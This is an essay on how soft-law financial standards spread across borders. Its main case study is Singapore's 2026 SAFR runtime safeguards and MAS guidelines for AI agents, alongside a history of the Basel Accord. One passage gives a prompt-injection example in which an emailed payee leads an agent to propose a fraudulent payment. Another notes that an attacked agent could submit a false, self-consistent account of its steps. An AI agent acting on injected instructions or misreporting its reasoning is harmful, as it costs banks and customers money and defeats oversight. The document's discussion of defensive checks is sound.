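# How soft-law standards from small jurisdictions spread to global AI governance

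## Soft law, small regulators and how rules cross borders

Soft law means written standards that are not legally binding but that their writers expect people to follow. Most international rules for banks and securities markets are soft law. National regulators write it too, and those of Singapore, Hong Kong and Switzerland write a good deal of it. Nothing they publish binds anyone abroad. For example, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has no power over a bank in Frankfurt that does no business in Singapore. Yet some guidance from these places has become international practice. The puzzle is how this guidance spreads, and how often other regulators adopted it rather than having the same idea independently at about the same time.

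All three jurisdictions are small in the sense that access to their home markets is not valuable enough, by itself, to make the rest of the world follow their rules. Hong Kong and Singapore are major financial centres, but a global bank that found their rules intolerable could leave and still be a global bank, which would not be true if it left the United States.

Small jurisdictions usually adopt rules developed elsewhere. MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010) describes sound regulation as largely consistent with international standards, but adapted to local conditions and sometimes stricter. CNPLaw's *Proposed amendments to the MAS Notice 626* describes a typical case from July 2014, when MAS proposed updating its money-laundering rules for banks to reflect the latest international recommendations. Cases where small jurisdictions' own rules spread abroad are exceptions that need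 explaining.

### Between statute and private standard

Scholars disagree about what makes law soft. Most of the definitions that Posner and Newman collect in *Voluntary Disruptions* are negative ones, such as not law, not a treaty or not binding. Abbott and Snidal (2000) treated softness as a matter of degree, with law becoming softer as it becomes less precise, imposes fewer obligations and delegates less interpretation and dispute resolution to third parties such as courts. Posner and Newman define soft law as "a set of codified advisory principles" without mutually agreed obligations. Their definition omits whether the body issuing the principles expects compliance, which regulators care about a great deal.

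That expectation is most visible in supervisory guidance, which states what a regulator expects from the firms it supervises but is not a legal rule. In Singapore, guidance is part of a hierarchy of instruments, which AML-CFT's *Regulatory instruments issued by MAS* reproduces. Acts of Parliament come first, followed by the subsidiary legislation that fills in their details, then directions to one institution or a whole class of them. These all have legal effect, but guidelines, which rank lower, do not. A firm that ignores a guideline commits no offence and pays no civil penalty, but MAS may count its conduct against it when assessing how risky the firm is. Codes also lack the force of law, yet a breach can bring a private reprimand or public censure. Private standards, such as a trade association's code of conduct, are outside the hierarchy, and no supervisor backs them unless a regulator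 decides to adopt them.

The weight of regulatory guidance depends on what the supervisor can do to a firm that disregards it, which varies more between countries than their similar terminology suggests. Guidance carries a lot of weight in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024) states that even its "statutory guidelines" do not themselves have the force of law. But a bank's failure to follow any guideline, statutory or not, may call into question whether it still meets the minimum criteria for authorization.

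American regulators have taken the opposite approach. In *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), the Federal Reserve adopted as a rule a 2018 statement by five agencies that guidance creates no binding obligations. Examiners may cite guidance for examples of safe practice, but they may not criticise a bank for "violating" it, and the agencies may not bring an enforcement action on that ground. Two public interest groups objected to the rule, one because it thought banks would feel freer to ignore guidance. The Federal Reserve adopted it anyway, and the equivalent from another US bank regulator, the OCC's *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, was still in force in August 2026. A paragraph copied word for word from the Hong Kong manual into an American one would therefore lose most of its force, because the threat to a bank's licence that backs it in Hong Kong is not part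 of the text.

The newest proposals concern AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions through software tools with some independence. In finance, an agent might initiate a payment, submit a trading order or approve a credit application, whereas an older system would only have recommended doing so, according to Fintech News Singapore. In July 2026, MAS and industry partners proposed runtime safeguards for these agents in a white paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). A runtime safeguard checks each action when a running agent proposes it. If an agent tries to send money, for example, the safeguard checks whether the agent has the authority to do so, then allows or blocks the payment. SAFR is softer than a guideline because it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards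 for financial institutions* (2026) points out. MAS's draft guidelines on AI risk management, by contrast, set out supervisory expectations (Ang and Samynathan, *Fintech 2026*, 2026).

### The international committees

Much of the soft law in finance comes from a handful of standard-setting bodies, that is, international committees of regulators that issue non-binding standards.

The best known is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulation, including how much capital a bank must hold. Its 45 members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions require consensus and have no legal force, but members commit to writing the standards into their domestic rules by a deadline. Countries outside the Committee have widely done the same, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis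 International Governance* notes, although they made no such commitment.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) plays the same role for the regulators of stock markets, brokers and funds. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering. Central Banking's *Book notes* cites the FATF's Forty Recommendations, along with the Basel accords, as examples of soft law.

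The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the other standard-setting bodies for the G20 group of large economies and fills gaps between them. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) creates no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB's *Articles of Association* (2013) let members recuse themselves from policy work that conflicts with their own legal or policy frameworks. Members still commit to implementing international standards and undergoing peer review.

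Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland belong to the FSB, but most small jurisdictions have no seat in its plenary, which makes its decisions. The number of seats a member gets depends partly on the size of its economy and financial markets. The membership list as amended in 2018 has one authority each for Hong Kong and Singapore, two for Switzerland and three for the United States.

### Four channels

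Political scientists call it diffusion when one place adopts a rule because another place did. The usual account of how this works comes from *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), a study of why free markets and democracy had spread so fast. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2000. The study's null hypothesis was that each government had decided independently, for domestic reasons. The alternative was that one government's choice might affect another's through four channels: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, uses the same four.

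**Coercion** occurs when a powerful state or lender changes the consequences a weaker state faces for refusing a policy. The International Monetary Fund does this when it attaches policy conditions to a loan. In a gentler form, large countries agree on something among themselves and leave others little choice but to join, as when Mexico liberalised its trade after the United States and Canada formed a free trade area. Simmons and colleagues treat the Basel Accord as a similar case. When coercion involves a small regulator, the regulator is almost always its target.

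Rules can spread through **competition**, when a government changes its rules because a rival's are drawing away investment or trade. One study in the same collection found developing countries much more likely to sign a treaty protecting foreign investors once their closest competitors had signed. In theory, this effect is strongest between economic equals, so Hong Kong would be expected to watch Singapore more closely than Washington watches either. Competition is also usually predicted to loosen rules. Guidance that adds to a bank's costs can spread this way only if it also brings in business, perhaps because firms or their customers will pay for certainty.

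Rules can spread through learning, when officials see what happened elsewhere and change their beliefs about what works. More countries signed investment treaties, for example, in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with inflows of foreign investment. A small regulator would presumably most like to claim that its rules spread this way, since good results count whatever the size of the place that produced them. But good results in financial supervision are very hard to see. MAS noted in 2010 that the absence of crises is not conclusive evidence that a system is stable, and that well-defined performance indicators for a regulatory framework seldom exist. Governments can also learn selectively. Rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

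**Emulation** occurs when governments copy what their peers or respected experts regard as proper, without being able to tell whether it works. It has led even governments with poor human rights records to sign human rights treaties. A small regulator with a good reputation can spread its standards this way, but emulation is also the channel most likely to produce paper compliance, where a government adopts a standard but does not apply or enforce it. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang of labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The others lacked the resources to follow through, and Simmons and colleagues doubt that bad faith was the main reason.

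Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. A finance ministry that follows IMF advice may want the loan, believe the economics, or both, and its own officials probably could not say how much each reason mattered. Learning from the two or three most discussed countries is hard to distinguish from emulation.

### Committees and multinational firms

Financial rules also spread through two other channels, one of which is the network of regulators. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that officials now conduct a good part of international cooperation directly with their counterparts abroad rather than through foreign ministries. Bank supervisors deal with other bank supervisors, for example, and judges with other judges.

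Chris Brummer, a law professor at Georgetown University, has applied a similar idea to finance. His *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance* (2010) contrasts finance with trade, where formal organisations direct coordination between states. Financial rules come from inter-agency bodies of ambiguous legal status, whose members make non-binding commitments. People often rely on these rules anyway, though Brummer also finds structural deficiencies in this arrangement that the World Trade Organization largely avoids. His *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* attributes this reliance to reputational, market and institutional pressures, which make soft law more coercive than classical theories of international law predict.

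Such a network gives a small regulator a chance to help draft its texts. If the regulator's staff join a working group on a new risk and already have a domestic document on it, the group can save months by starting from that document. If the committee adopts something close to it, the small regulator's ideas go out under the committee's name, and if the result is a formal standard, members have already committed to implement it. The Basel Committee also issues "sound practices", which generally describe what supervisors and banks already do, and encourages members to compare their own practices with these. A regulator that acted early may find its practice described there without having had to persuade anyone to adopt a rule. Because the committee decides by consensus, a small member can block a text but cannot force one through over others' objections.

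The other channel is the multinational firm. A bank with branches in thirty countries has to satisfy thirty supervisors. It can run a separate control system for each, or apply one that meets the strictest demand everywhere, and the choice depends mostly on cost. When it picks the single system, one country's expectation becomes practice in places whose regulators have never read the document. Software vendors can have the same effect if they build a requirement into a product they sell worldwide. This effect is hard to prove because banks seldom publish their internal control manuals, and a bank that says it applies one global policy may be describing an aspiration. A firm can also confine the costly control to the branch that needs it.

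### Why a small jurisdiction cannot copy Brussels

The usual explanation for how one jurisdiction's rules spread worldwide is the size of its market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded the argument in a 2020 book. When the European Union writes a strict rule, companies accept it because they are unwilling to give up European customers. Where separate product lines or procedures would cost more than they save, companies apply the European rule everywhere. Some then lobby their own governments to adopt it so that domestic rivals bear the same cost.

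Bradford sets five conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. The thing it regulates must be unable to move to another jurisdiction. And firms must find it impractical or uneconomic to follow strict rules in one market and lax rules in another.

Singapore and Switzerland can meet several of these conditions. Both have capable regulators, and a bank in Zurich finds it as hard to split its operations as one in Paris does. But their markets are too small, and good drafting can't change that. They are also weak on immobility, because a trading desk can move from Singapore to Tokyo, unlike a consumer in Lyon, who stays put. For this reason, Bradford regards capital as a poor target for the effect even when the European Union is the regulator.

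Multinational firms therefore treat rules from small jurisdictions differently. A firm will apply a European rule worldwide because it won't give up the European market. It will do the same with a Singaporean rule only if the rule is cheap to follow, useful in itself, or close to what larger regulators already ask for or seem likely to ask for soon.

### Telling diffusion from coincidence

Regulators like to report that others have followed them, but similarity between two documents is weak evidence that they did. Governments often respond to the same event in the same way independently of each other, which is the possibility behind the null hypothesis of Simmons and colleagues. Four questions help to distinguish following from independent response.

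1. **Did the small jurisdiction come first?** Publication dates are a start, but drafts and consultation papers matter more, because regulators show each other unfinished work. A final text from 2020 may descend from a draft that circulated in 2017.

2. **Did the later adopter borrow text or structure?** Distinctive wording is good evidence, and so is an unusual threshold or the same categories in the same order. Shared appeals to "accountability" or "transparency" are worth almost nothing. Occasionally a regulator settles the matter in writing. The HKMA manual thanks the Basel Committee for permission to reproduce its terms, guidelines and principles, which is clear proof of borrowing, though from the international body to the small one. It also shows how the question can mislead: two regulators that both copied from Basel will look as if they had copied from each other.

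3. **Do records show contact?** A citation is best. Failing that, a joint working group, a seconded official or a response to a consultation will do. Early research on American states, which Simmons and colleagues cite, found that policies spread more where officials were in closer contact.

4. **Does a common cause, or a larger state, explain the match better?** A banking crisis or a new technology reaches many regulators in the same year. And if Singapore and a second country both moved soon after the United States did, the simplest reading is that both were following the United States.

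A case can pass the first three questions and still fail the fourth, which is also the hardest to answer for a single document. Simmons and colleagues could draw on studies of many countries over many years, in which researchers could test whether trade rivalry or dependence on the IMF predicted adoption after accounting for domestic conditions. With a single guideline, researchers can't observe what would have happened without Singapore. A claim of influence is strong if the dates, wording and contact all support it and no better rival explanation is apparent. If only the dates and a general likeness hold up, the small jurisdiction was early but its influence remains unproven.

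## Singapore's 2026 guidance on AI agents in finance

MAS addressed AI agents three times in the second half of 2026. In July it published SAFR, a voluntary design for checking an agent's actions before they take effect. In October it issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which cover every use of AI in finance and which it expects firms to follow. In November it announced a protocol for verifying the agents that customers use to deal with their banks. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has a separate framework for agents in other sectors.

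SAFR came out of BuildFin.ai, a programme in which MAS works with banks, technology companies and researchers to develop AI for finance. According to Boksic's *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (2026), eight industry members contributed to the 22-page white paper, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring traffic between computer systems, so the article emphasises how much monitoring SAFR would need, but it also quotes the white paper extensively. The four firms it names all do most of their business outside Singapore. If multinational firms spread SAFR to other countries, some of them will have helped to write it.

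Boksic lists the three problems the white paper starts from. Banks test AI models before deployment and audit them afterwards, but check nothing at the moment an agent acts. When a system refers a decision to an employee, it does so through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. And every institution has built its own guardrails, which don't work with anyone else's. A bank could improve its checks and referrals on its own, but only a shared standard can make guardrails compatible, which is probably the best reason for publishing one.

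### How the checks work

Under SAFR, an agent cannot act directly on a payment system or trading venue. It must first submit a governance envelope, a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The envelope also lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it ran in reaching its proposal. Four components then process the envelope.

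The agent identity component must match the proposal to an agent in the institution's register before anything else happens, so that the institution can attribute each action to a known agent. This is difficult because, as Boksic points out, if two agents look identical in a bank's logs, or an agent looks like a human developer testing the same system, a register won't help the bank tell them apart.

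The controls repository holds the institution's rules in a form that software can apply. The rules come from the institution's policies, regulation, the terms of particular products and user mandates. Some controls check questions with definite answers, such as whether a payment would exceed an exposure limit. Others are specific to AI and often produce only a probability, such as checks on whether the agent's evidence is good enough or whether someone has tampered with the envelope.

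The disposition engine compares the proposal with the relevant controls and assigns one of SAFR's four outcomes: the action goes ahead automatically ("auto-execute"), is refused ("deny"), goes to a person for a decision ("escalate"), or goes ahead with a flag for monitoring ("observe"). Institutions calibrate the engine using five factors: how easily they could reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly a customer could suffer, how sensitive the matter is in regulatory terms, and how unusual it is.

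The audit log stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome, the reason for it and the time each stage took. The software can add entries but not remove them, and any tampering leaves a trace. The white paper calls for a log independent of anyone with an interest in how events are later described, which rules out a log kept by the agent itself.

Much of this is familiar banking practice. Banks have long required a second employee to approve large payments, known as four-eyes approval. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a legal briefing on the white paper, describes SAFR's checkpoint as the machine-speed equivalent. But somebody has to write the checkpoint's approval logic as code in advance. An experienced treasury officer may refuse a payment because it seems odd, but the disposition engine can do so only if the institution has already defined "odd", which requires a record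 of what its agents normally do.

### Three payments

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The figures here are invented. The agent may pay any supplier on an approved list up to S$50,000 at a time. Larger payments to these suppliers need a treasury officer's approval, and the agent may not pay anyone else. The agent proposes three payments.

| Proposed payment (invented figures) | What the checks find | Outcome |
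|---|---|---|
| S$20,000 to a listed supplier, matching an invoice | Registered agent, approved payee, amount within the limit | Goes ahead automatically |
| S$180,000 to the same supplier, matching an invoice | Registered agent, approved payee, amount over the limit | Goes to a treasury officer |
| S$30,000 to an account whose details arrived by email that morning | Registered agent, amount within the limit, payee not on the list | Refused |

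The S$30,000 payment shows why a check at the moment of action is useful. The email may have been a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and tests before release may not have included an email like it. The checkpoint only has to find that the account is not on the list, so it doesn't need to detect the deception or work out why the agent is trying to make the payment.

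None of these payments leads to the fourth outcome, in which a payment goes ahead but is flagged. The S$20,000 payment might have done so if the agent had proposed it at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to a supplier the bank normally pays at the end of the month. The payment would break no rule and the sum is small, so the bank might let it through and have someone look at it on Monday.

Suppose the agent proposes ten payments of S$45,000 to a listed supplier in one afternoon. Each is within the limit, but together they total S$450,000. Nothing stops them unless the bank has also set a daily limit or told the engine to treat a burst of payments as unusual. SAFR provides a place to apply such rules, but the bank has to come up with them.

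Because SAFR leaves the limits to each institution, it is easy to accept in Frankfurt or New York, where local supervisors will have their own views about limits. But two banks could both install all four components and have very different protection, because one wrote careful controls and the other wrote loose ones. A foreign supervisor would therefore learn little from hearing that a bank "uses SAFR" and would have to read the bank's rulebook.

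### Installing it

According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install SAFR in two ways. With native integration, the bank builds the agent to produce a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway is presumably easier for a bank that already has agents running, or that bought them from a vendor and cannot rebuild them. But an intercepted request shows what the agent is trying to do, not necessarily why.

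With native integration, the agent itself supplies the reasons. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could lead an agent to submit a false but entirely self-consistent account of its steps. Boksic proposes comparing the agent's account with an independent record of its traffic. Treblle sells this kind of record, but the proposal is still sensible. In the example above, the list of approved payees protects the bank whatever the agent reports, but a rule such as "pay only if the agent has checked the invoice" protects it only if someone can confirm that the agent did.

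SAFR is a specification, and each institution has to build or buy the components because MAS does not run them for firms. Boksic warns that a pilot could turn into an eighteen-month infrastructure project at a bank without good records of its own traffic. That figure is a vendor's illustration, not a measurement, but the underlying point seems right, and the cost would weigh most on small banks. Boksic's article appeared on 17 July 2026, two weeks after SAFR, and presents an existing commercial product as the groundwork for a Singaporean white paper. So at least one of the vendors that might carry SAFR abroad was already using it in its marketing.

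### Trials without published results

SAFR's backers present it as a design with practical uses. Fintech News Singapore lists use cases from the card networks Mastercard and Visa; the payments company Ant International; Circle, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar; the Singaporean bank OCBC and its private banking arm, Bank of Singapore; and the Canadian insurer Manulife.

The examples come from three areas. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within preset limits. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments that help staff with compliance reviews. In client engagement, they draft material for staff within approved content limits. Only the payments work clearly has agents moving money without a person involved. The other two produce documents for an employee to use, who has a fair chance of noticing a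 mistake before it does harm. They are reasonable places to start, but they demand less of a runtime safeguard than payments do.

How far the firms have gone in using the framework is unclear. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that, according to MAS, industry members have "applied" the framework. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) and A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* both describe the same work as testing. Both terms could cover anything from a demonstration with made-up payments to a system that handles real payments every day.

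None of these accounts includes results. They mention more efficient payments and faster, more consistent reviews, but do not give the number of actions checked, the share that went to a person, or how often the checks blocked a legitimate payment or let a bad one through. They also do not compare agents with and without the checkpoint. A bank in another country would therefore have to run its own trial to find out whether SAFR works.

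The lack of figures also limits how SAFR can spread for now, because foreign regulators can't learn from outcomes that nobody has reported. If they adopt something like SAFR in the next year or so, they will probably be relying on MAS's reputation or on large firms' role in writing it, which is closer to emulation than to learning.

Better evidence may come from the Future of Finance Institute, which MAS announced in June 2026 to help spread new financial technology. The institute is to support SAFR through industry pilots and through sandboxes, where firms test new products under a regulator's supervision. It will also write guides for deploying agents with appropriate safeguards, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation*. MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026) reports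 that the institute has since started work, with AI as its first subject. MAS has also invited more firms to join the BuildFin.ai work group and contribute to later versions of SAFR.

### Will supervisors ask about SAFR anyway?

The white paper disclaims any regulatory status, and Baker McKenzie notes that it also does not "prescribe or anticipate future directions" for guidance or supervisory expectations. Baker McKenzie calls it an MAS Information Paper, while MAS's own announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), calls it an industry white paper.

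Charltons Quantum nevertheless tells firms that deploy agents in Singapore to assume that future inspections will cover their alignment with SAFR, "whatever its formal status today". It also advises them to join the work group now, while they can still influence the next version. The two firms' views are compatible, since Baker McKenzie describes what the document is and Charltons Quantum predicts what MAS will do with it.

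To support the prediction, Charltons Quantum argues that MAS's AI frameworks begin as voluntary documents written with industry and later become supervisory expectations, and it cites three precedents. In 2018, MAS issued the FEAT principles, 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI. From 2019, the Veritas project worked with industry consortia to turn these into methods for assessing actual systems. Project MindForge then extended the work to generative AI. Its second phase ended in March 2026 with a risk management toolkit from a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners (MAS, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). SAFR builds on that toolkit. In October 2026, MAS issued formal guidelines on AI risk.

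Guidance for banks in Singapore has moved broadly in the predicted direction, from ethical principles they could consult in 2018 to supervisory expectations that will apply from October 2027. But this is weaker evidence for the prediction than it first appears.

The final guidelines came eight years after FEAT and start to apply nine years after it. A firm deciding what to build for its agents next year cannot plan much around a process that slow.

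The voluntary documents also did not lead directly to the guidelines. Fintech News Singapore traces the draft guidelines to MAS's 2024 review of how major banks were using AI and to discussions with financial institutions. Such reviews are an ordinary part of supervision. Fintech News Singapore also attributes the change to AI's move from simple automation to generative models and increasingly autonomous systems. MAS had plenty of other reasons to write guidelines on AI, and might well have done so in 2025 even if FEAT had never existed.

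MAS published its draft guidelines in November 2025, four months before the MindForge toolkit, so the order was partly the reverse of what Charltons Quantum suggests. The law firm Linklaters reports that MindForge's handbook for executives was intended to accompany the proposed guidelines and help firms implement them.

It is more accurate to count FEAT, Veritas and MindForge as one precedent than as three, because they belong to a single line of work by one regulator, which led to one set of guidelines.

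A more modest version of the prediction is still quite likely to come true. The October guidelines cover all forms of AI, so an inspector can ask a bank how it controls its agents without mentioning SAFR. A bank that has installed SAFR can answer in a format that MAS helped to design, while a bank with another system has to explain why it is just as good. SAFR would then work much as the MindForge handbook was meant to, as an unofficial manual for official expectations, with no change in its legal status. If so, Charltons Quantum's advice is sensible even if it oversimplifies the history. The 2027 consultation on agents, which MAS announced together with the guidelines, should show fairly soon whether any of SAFR is becoming an expectation in its own right.

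### The Guidelines of October 2026

MAS proposed the guidelines in a consultation paper, announced in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (MAS, 2025), and accepted comments until 31 January 2026. The final version followed on 7 October. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that it applies to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. It therefore covers a small insurer with a chatbot as well as a global bank with agents in its treasury.

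MAS will expect each institution to apply the guidelines in proportion to its risks, and to decide how best to meet them given the nature and scale of its use of AI. MAS said that respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for this approach, which isn't surprising, since the alternative would have been a fixed list of requirements.

Boards and senior managers are to oversee AI risk, with clear accountability. This includes deciding how much AI risk the institution is willing to take and setting policies and procedures to match. Institutions are also to identify, assess and manage risks from a system's development to its retirement. Techgoondu (2025) describes some of the risks MAS had in mind when it wrote the draft, including prompt injection, attackers corrupting a model's data, and leaks of customer information to outside AI tools.

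CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are responsible for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, if they use it to deliver their services. If a bank's agent runs on an American company's model and sends money to the wrong place, the bank cannot refer MAS to that company. The bank has to satisfy itself that the system is safe enough or put its own controls around it. SAFR's gateway would be one way to add those controls, because it does not require the bank to change the agent or see inside it.

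The guidelines take effect in two stages. Sections 3 and 4 apply from 7 October 2027, and institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet sections 5 and 6. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, describes the 2027 stage as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 stage as covering controls over the AI life cycle and the capability to manage AI. The draft proposed a single 12-month transition, so MAS gave institutions an extra year for part of the work. Checks on an agent in operation would most naturally count as life cycle controls, in which case the expectations closest to SAFR are among the last to apply.

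These provisions are guidelines, so ignoring them can at most worsen MAS's risk assessment of a firm. Digital Policy Alert nevertheless describes them in terms that suit a law, as "requirements" that "enter into force".

The guidelines are not binding, but a firm that ignores them can still face consequences. If a bank's board has set no limits on AI risk by the end of 2027, MAS can treat the omission as a sign of weak governance and supervise the bank more closely. If one of the bank's AI systems then fails and customers lose money, the bank will also have to explain why it disregarded an expectation that had been public for over a year. If MAS decides that guidelines are not enough, it can put the same content into a binding direction. Most banks will find it easier to comply, or at least to produce documents showing that they have.

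All of this depends on MAS's authority over the firm, which covers a German bank's Singapore branch but not its head office in Frankfurt.

Singapore does not appear to have acted alone in issuing the guidelines. When MAS announced them, it noted that financial regulators and international bodies were already "highlighting the need to manage AI risks effectively" while allowing firms to benefit from AI. If another country publishes similar guidelines in 2027, with board oversight, life cycle controls and responsibility for third parties, the similarity will be weak evidence that it followed Singapore, because regulators have asked for these things in other areas of risk for years. SAFR's influence would be easier to trace, because a foreign document that included a governance envelope, or the same four outcomes under the same names, would almost certainly have taken them from Singapore.

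### Agents that belong to customers

SAFR works best for agents that an institution runs itself, because the institution can register them and write their mandates. It is harder to apply to a customer's agent, such as an AI assistant asked to pay bills or move savings to an account with a better rate. The bank did not build the assistant, may never have encountered it, and does not know what the customer told it to do.

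At present, the easiest way for customers to let an AI agent use their financial accounts is to hand over a username and password. Chia Der Jiun, MAS's managing director, warned against this at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November 2026. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that Chia considers the safeguards still too weak. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks to the bank just like the customer and can do everything the customer can, so the customer cannot limit it to paying the electricity bill, for example. But customers have few better options, because many financial institutions have yet to set terms or open channels for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

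MAS's answer is a common "know your agent" protocol, named after "know your customer", the term for banks' identity checks on their customers. The protocol is to let a customer's agent and a financial institution exchange information that both sides can trust, so that the institution can establish which agent it is dealing with, who authorised it and what its mandate allows. Banks would verify agents this way before letting them carry out transactions, according to CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026). In SAFR's terms, the protocol would extend the agent identity check to outside agents and give the controls repository a reliable statement of the customer's mandate. The day before Chia spoke, Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, announced that the government had also made safe transactions by agents one of three national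 AI missions for finance (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

For now, the protocol is a plan. Visa already had its Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard had Verifiable Intent, and Ant International had its Agentic Mobile Protocol. In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they would work on making their approaches compatible, though they committed only to "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". They want to link every agent to a verified operator, assess agents against shared security and behavioural requirements, and monitor their transactions continuously. Each network would still do its own verification and decide what to allow.

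The press release is the clearest evidence so far that SAFR has influenced what large firms do, since the companies say their work builds on SAFR and plan to do that work through BuildFin.ai. But they are hardly independent adopters, because all three had contributed use cases to SAFR and the part of their work that builds on it concerns payments in Singapore.

Verification may nonetheless spread more easily than the rest of SAFR. A bank can benefit from internal controls that no other bank uses, but an identity protocol is useful only if both the agent and the bank support it. Each new participant therefore gives others a reason to join, and the company behind a popular agent will not want to support a different protocol in every country. Card networks have the same incentive, however, and far more reach than MAS. Mastercard and Visa each operate in more than 200 countries and territories.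 If a common way of verifying agents takes hold abroad, banks there may well encounter it first in a card network's rules, and it could then be hard to tell how much of it came from Singapore.

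## The Basel capital standards and the countries that had no vote

The Basel capital standards set the minimum capital that a bank should hold. Capital is the shareholders' money and retained profit that absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Twelve countries agreed on the first version, the Basel Accord, in 1988. By 2005 about 120 countries had reportedly adopted it, although it bound none of them and most, including Singapore and Hong Kong, had no seat on the Basel Committee. Because large states led the work on the Accord, its success is weak evidence of what a small regulator can do alone. But its spread is well documented, so it shows why other countries adopted a voluntary text and how much of it they kept.

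### How two countries hurried the other ten

In the early 1980s, several Latin American governments could no longer pay their debts. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American banks had lent 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone. Congress agreed to contribute the $8.4 billion needed from the United States for a rescue through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but wanted American banks to hold more capital in future. The banks objected that stricter rules would handicap them against foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones. In 1983 Congress therefore directed the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital too.

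The first attempt at a common capital standard failed in 1984, when Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed minimum capital of 5 percent of total assets and his fellow central bank governors rejected it (Amrein 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). The Basel Committee kept working, but its members could not easily compare their banks because each country defined capital differently.

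The Americans then negotiated with the British instead. After three months of talks, the two countries announced a common measure of capital in January 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presents the measure as a response to demands from international banks. Japan joined later that year. The rest of the Committee faced a deal among three of the world's largest banking powers, and it agreed on its own version by December.

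The US audit office's *International Banking* (GAO, 1991) concluded that the bilateral proposal "laid the foundation" for the Accord. Both texts sort a bank's assets into five risk classes. The Bank of England notice weights these classes at 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent, and the Accord changed only the 25 percent weight, to 20 percent.

The idea was older than the deal, however. The Bank of England had used risk weights for several years, and a European advisory committee had devised a scheme with weights of 0, 20 and 100 percent. Some officials sat on both the European and the Basel committees. Hansard's *International Banking Supervision* records a British minister telling Parliament in 1987 that the bilateral agreement drew on discussions in Basel and Brussels. So the United States and Britain set the deadline and much of the final form, but many of the ideas came from committees that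 included smaller countries.

Switzerland had a seat, and the Accord allowed one of its existing practices. Since 1961 Swiss banks had counted hidden reserves, which do not appear in their published accounts, towards their required capital. The British and Americans had their own views about what should count, and the Accord accommodated these traditions by dividing capital into two tiers. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. Each country could choose what to allow in the rest from a list that included undisclosed reserves.

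### A shared problem or an American advantage?

Ethan Kapstein, one of the first scholars to write about the Accord, explained it as cooperation on a shared problem. Governments wanted their banks to be competitive, so each had a reason to loosen its rules, and this weakened the banking system for everyone. Kapstein argued that governments could agree on a common minimum standard because market pressures, growing shared knowledge among regulators, and American and British leadership all pushed them toward one.

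Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, rejected the idea that everyone gained. In their account, American politicians were caught between voters who were angry about bailing out banks and banks that opposed any rule their competitors could ignore. An international standard solved both problems by moving some of the cost to Japanese banks. They argued that other governments signed because the United States had used its power over access to financial markets to make the existing arrangement impossible to keep.

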